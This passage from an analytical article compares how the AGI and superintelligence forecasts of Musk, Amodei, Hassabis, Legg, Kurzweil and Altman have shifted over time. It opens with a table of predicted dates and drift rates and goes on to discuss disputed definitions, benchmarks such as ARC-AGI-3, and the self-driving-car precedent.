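| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Probably | End of 2025 | 1.7 | −2 |
| Musk, mid-2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | For sure | By end of 2026 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman AI for everything digital | Will | By end of 2027 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
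| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that talks like an educated person for an hour | Could | 2025–2026 | 2–3 | |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | Quite likely | 2027 to early 2028 | 2–3 | 1 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Could, at the earliest | 2027 to early 2028 | 1–2 | 0 |
| Hassabis, autumn 2024 | AGI | As soon as | 2034 | 10 | |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI | Probably | 2028–2030 | 3–5 | about −20 |
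| Hassabis, December 2025 | AGI | Could | 2030–2035 | 5–10 | 5 |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | Might | About 2030 or sooner | 4 | −7 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Could | 2028–2029 | 2–3 | −3 |
| Legg, December 2011 | Roughly human-level AGI | Full distribution | Median about 2027 | 15 | |
| Legg, 2023 | AGI | 50% | By 2028 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Legg, late 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% | By 2028 | 2–3 | 0 |
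| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible | 2030 or later | "A few thousand days" | |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | Probably | By January 2029 | Up to 4 | Not comparable |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI that does things people cannot | Very surprised if not | By 2030 | Up to 5 | Not comparable |
| Altman, September 2026 | Superintelligence | May happen | "Short-term" | No figure | Not comparable |

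### Musk's date since 2024

Since 2024, Musk's predicted date has moved later by almost a year each year. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Fortune, 2024). In mid-2025, in a statement included in jessicata's list of predictions, he said that digital superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure". By the end of August 2026 he was predicting 2027.

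His date for AGI also moved from 2025 to 2026. When a product manager at Google asked him in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In December 2025, Business Insider reported that he had told xAI's staff they might achieve AGI as soon as 2026. Early in 2026, he called it "the year of the Singularity", according to Electrek (2026). In September, Jin (2026) reported in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* that he expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

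The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares Musk's statements of April 2024 and August 2026 and argues that Musk did little more than change the year. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply. He also notes that Musk tends to err in the direction that raises his companies' share prices.

Musk's drift rate depends on the starting point. In 2022 he said that AGI would most likely exist by 2029, a date that Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. By August 2026 his date had moved about two years earlier, a drift rate of −0.5. But in 2020 he had said less than five years, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks failed predictions. Measured from 2020, the drift rate is 0.4. So "always next year" describes only what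 he has said since 2024. Those short forecasts began after he founded xAI in 2023, which fits a commercial motive, but they also followed the release of GPT-4 that year.

jessicata judged the April 2024 prediction "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Musk may not regard 2026 as a second miss. On 22 November he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* (2026). Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. About a week after his announcement, Musk was using the future tense again. According to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*,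 he wrote that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields". The two posts are compatible only if something can be a superintelligence before it outperforms people in every field.

### Did Amodei repeat "two to three years"?

Critics accuse Amodei of the same habit. He said "two or three years" in August 2023 and "2-3 years" in January 2025. If he meant the same thing both times, his predicted date moved seventeen months later in seventeen months, a drift rate of 1.

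But the two statements were about different levels of ability. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei said that it depended on the threshold, and that a system that seemed like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In January 2025, in a statement jessicata quotes, he was talking about systems "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Holding a good conversation is much easier than doing almost everyone's work, so he could have expected the first kind of system by 2026 and the second by 2027 all along.

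The critics still have a point, because Patel had asked about human-level AI and a listener could easily have taken Amodei's answer as a date for it. The words Amodei has used for the two levels, "well-educated" and "highly intelligent", also sound similar. But by August 2026, when the three years ended, chatbots arguably did match his 2023 description.

Amodei's written forecasts name calendar years, so readers can check them more easily. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In a February 2025 statement, he predicted AI comparable to a country full of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. These dates are close to, or slightly earlier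 than, the one he gave aloud in January 2025.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. That means 2027 to early 2028, the same range as a year before. His date for the harder target has therefore stayed fixed since January 2025, and the horizon has shrunk by a year. His confidence may have changed, though. His earlier phrase, "quite likely" in two to three years, sounds like a central estimate, while the later one, "as little as" one to two years, gives only the early end of a range. His median could have moved later even though the years he names are the same.

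Amodei has predicted nearer events too early. In 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and jessicata marked this false at the six-month point. A reader replied that Amodei might have meant lines of code, of which AI produces a great many, but jessicata thought the share of code that large technology companies merge into their products was a better measure. She expected that share to be below 90%.

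### Hassabis returns to an earlier date

Hassabis shortened his horizon from about ten years in autumn 2024 to "probably three to five" in January 2025. OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, in December, and other company heads became more confident around the same time. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis had returned to five to ten years by December 2025, then estimated about 2030 in May 2026 and two to three years in October.

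"I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine in October 2026. His predicted date was earlier than the one he gave in December 2025, but almost the same as the one he gave in January 2025. He said three to five years in January 2025 and two to three years in October 2026, and both ranges centre on 2029. His drift rate over those 21 months is about 0.1, even though some of the dates he predicted in between were years apart.

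Reporters disagree about how much his forecast last changed. The *Journal* put his earlier 2026 estimate at three to five years, but The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that other outlets cite longer ranges from his appearances at Davos and at a summit in India. His predicted date moved about nine months earlier if his estimate at the start of 2026 was three to five years, and over four years earlier if it was still five to ten.

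Tom's Guide also reports that Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Like the wish to attract investors, this motive encourages early predictions, but someone with nothing to sell could also have it. It also makes it harder to tell how much of the change since May reflects his private estimate. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he stopped running DeepMind day to day in August 2026 to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

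His target has been more stable than most. In 2025 he wanted an AI that could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. In October 2026 he proposed much the same test. The Free Press Journal describes an AI that knows nothing after 1911 and has to derive general relativity, while in Exame's version it starts with the knowledge of 1901 and has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Either test would be much harder than a conversation or a set of office tasks. In April 2026 he said that current systems still couldn't learn continuously from experience, tended to lose track of information in long tasks, and reasoned unreliably.

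### The oldest dates have moved least

At the end of 2009, before he had a company to promote, Legg (2009) wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He then worked out a probability distribution in which the most likely year was still 2025 and the mean was 2028, and he was 90% sure that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He explained that he hadn't become more pessimistic, and that the mean was later than the most likely year because of the chance he gave to the 2030s.

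At the end of 2011, Legg repeated his most likely year and his mean of 2028, in a passage quoted in Shakirov's *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016). This time he specified a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates and, with his figures, a median of about 2027. By 2023 he was giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which made 2028 his median. His median had therefore moved about a year later in twelve years, a drift rate of 0.1. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* nevertheless presents the forecast as unchanged since 2011.

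Legg's 2011 forecast gave AGI about a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If he had learned nothing in the next fourteen years except that AGI had not arrived, that chance should have fallen to about 35%, and his median date should have moved to the middle of 2030. At the end of 2025 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, so either he thought progress had been better than he expected in 2011 or he failed to allow for the years that had passed. The success of language models makes the first explanation reasonable.

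His target may also have become easier. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his 2028 date now refers to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. If his early forecasts were about full AGI, his date for it has moved from about 2027 to between 2031 and 2034, a drift rate of 0.4.

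Two of his shorter-term predictions came true late. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach a billion billion operations per second by 2020, and the American machine Frontier did so in 2022. In 2011 he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came out in 2022. It was a single network that could describe images, chat and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound.

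Carl Shulman, commenting on the 2009 post, objected more to Legg's confidence than to his date. He argued that to be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window, which still has ten years left, Legg needed to explain why equally well-informed people disagreed. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the study about pharaohs' reigns, as one who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI research, and that the people he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample.

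Ray Kurzweil's date is even more clearly fixed. He predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and gave the same year in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His drift rate over those 25 years is 0, and his horizon fell from 30 years to five. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with a total of $20,000 at stake. They agreed on rules that include three judges and two-hour interviews, so the bet will have a clear result even if people disagree about what AGI means.

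### Altman's statements and OpenAI's goals

Altman has seldom given dates for the same event twice. In January 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term ending in January 2029. That September he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if AI couldn't do things beyond human ability by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). The later date doesn't show that he had become more pessimistic, because "very surprised" implies more confidence than "probably". Someone could give AGI a 60% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2030.

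Altman's comments on superintelligence are harder to reconcile. He told *Die Welt* that in "another couple of years" it would be very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. In an interview a year later, which Marcus criticises, he said that the year before he had not expected to be on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that now "it may happen". "Plausible" is weaker than "expected", so he didn't strictly contradict himself. But people who remember their old forecasts as giving later dates than they did will overstate how much their forecasts have changed.

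Fortune published its article about the *Die Welt* interview in September 2025 and reran a version in June 2026 with "another couple of years" unchanged. A reader counting from the second date would get 2028 instead of 2027.

OpenAI's goals for its own research have clearer dates. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal. The date for the second is still March 2028, so its drift rate over those eleven months is 0.

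A company can aim for a date that it has less than an even chance of meeting, so a goal is not a forecast. OpenAI also judged its own success, using its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The 2028 goal will be a better test if OpenAI specifies beforehand how much human help an automated researcher may have.

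### The precedent of self-driving cars

Sceptics argue that company heads keep predicting that a breakthrough is the same number of years away, and they point to Musk's promises about self-driving cars. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The drift rate between those two statements is about 0.9. He made similar promises in most years up to 2025. When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car to monitor the driving.

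Anyone who believed these promises in 2015 would have been wrong for a decade. This precedent is weaker evidence about other company heads, because Musk is late with many things. Fortune notes that he once planned to send SpaceX to Mars by 2024, that the date had slipped to 2029 by the time the article was published, and that Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late. Amodei's dates for the harder target have not moved steadily later since January 2025, and neither have Hassabis's.

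Another company did introduce driverless taxis, though in a more limited form. Alphabet's Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities. Someone who concluded in April 2019, based on Musk's record, that driverless taxis were still far off would have been wrong within eighteen months.

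These taxis operate only in areas the company has chosen. Engineers call this level 4 automation, while a level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions. No level 5 car existed in November 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied to Musk's announcement of superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that he pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Tesla has billions of hours of training data. One reader answered that the teenager also had 17 years of training, and another replied that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers.

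LeCun's objection about driving counts against the claim that superintelligence has arrived, if the word covers everything people can do. Musk's August forecast explicitly excluded anything that "requires shaping atoms", so the objection doesn't affect it. His September forecast covered all fields, so driving is relevant to it.

Defenders of the laboratory heads reply that AI has progressed fast enough to justify short horizons even when a particular date was wrong. Mathematics is their best example. In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and jessicata marked the prediction false. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. If Alpöge's proof of it stands, McLau was less than a year early, although a model from one of OpenAI's rivals did the work alongside a mathematician.

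OpenAI was too cautious on the same subject. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a very large discovery, and it would come two years before OpenAI expected anything more than very small ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, attributes the claim of a proof to the Anthropic mathematician himself. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified, but stresses that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. So the result is evidence of fast progress in mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI can replace a mathematician.

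### Nobody agrees on what would count

The deadlines for several of these forecasts have passed, and people still disagree about whether they were right. In December 2025 Altman said on the *Big Technology* podcast that AGI "went whooshing by" without changing the world much, and he suggested turning to superintelligence instead. If AGI has already arrived, his forecast from January of that year came true three years early. By Legg's definition of full AGI, the forecast still has about two years to run. Altman did not specify a test for it, so neither reading is wrong.

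Differences between definitions can easily affect the drift rate more than real changes of opinion do. If a forecaster predicts "AGI" in 2028, meaning Legg's minimal version, and a year later predicts "AGI" in 2031 to 2034, meaning the full version, the drift rate is 3 to 6 even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Switching to an easier target lowers the drift rate and can make a forecast that was about to fail look like a success.

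The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 62.7% with its standard software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and Marcus also rejected the idea. A higher score could not have settled the dispute, because the foundation does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI.

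More specific tests help less than one would hope, because someone still has to run them and both sides have to accept the judge. At the end of 2024 Marcus set ten tasks that he thought AI would struggle with, some of them within reach of ordinary people. In September 2026 he put the number that AI had solved at "approximately zero". But at the end of 2025 jessicata thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, and one of her readers thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code that another task required.

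Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived even after it had. He may be right, but a believer can use that argument to dismiss any objection, even a correct one. Enthusiasts can also announce success too early. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that when Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, he did not name the system or offer specific evidence.

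Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 will soon raise the same problem. Anthropic described AI that matches or exceeds the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to someone doing digital work. One of jessicata's readers pointed out that Anthropic also referred to tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, whereas discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years. On that reading, AI could meet the description without making one. Anthropic also listed an ability to "interface with the physical world" but didn't specify how well a system would have to do it.
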